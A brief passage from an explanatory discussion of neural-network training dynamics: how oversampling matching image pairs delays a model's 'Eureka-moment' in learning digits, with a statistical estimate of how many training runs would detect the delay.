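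| frequency of individual people (Zucchet and colleagues) | shorter plateau, then slower for rare people | some evidence repeats more often |

If researchers raise q only by drawing matching pairs more often, the image task most resembles the case of a separate shortcut, because the model learns nothing about the digits from reading the more likely picture. The model will most likely take longer to learn the digits, and the gradient calculation supports this prediction.

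The predicted delay would be hard to detect at q = 0.65, where it is about 10%, or 21 epochs on top of the balanced average of 207. Successful runs in the balanced task had a standard deviation of 47 epochs, so detecting the delay reliably would take about 80 successful runs at each value of q. Hoffmann and colleagues had seven in the balanced task. At q = 0.9 the predicted wait is almost three times the balanced average, so a few dozen runs would be enough, provided that training lasts well beyond 300 epochs and the threshold for a Eureka-moment is above the shortcut's accuracy.
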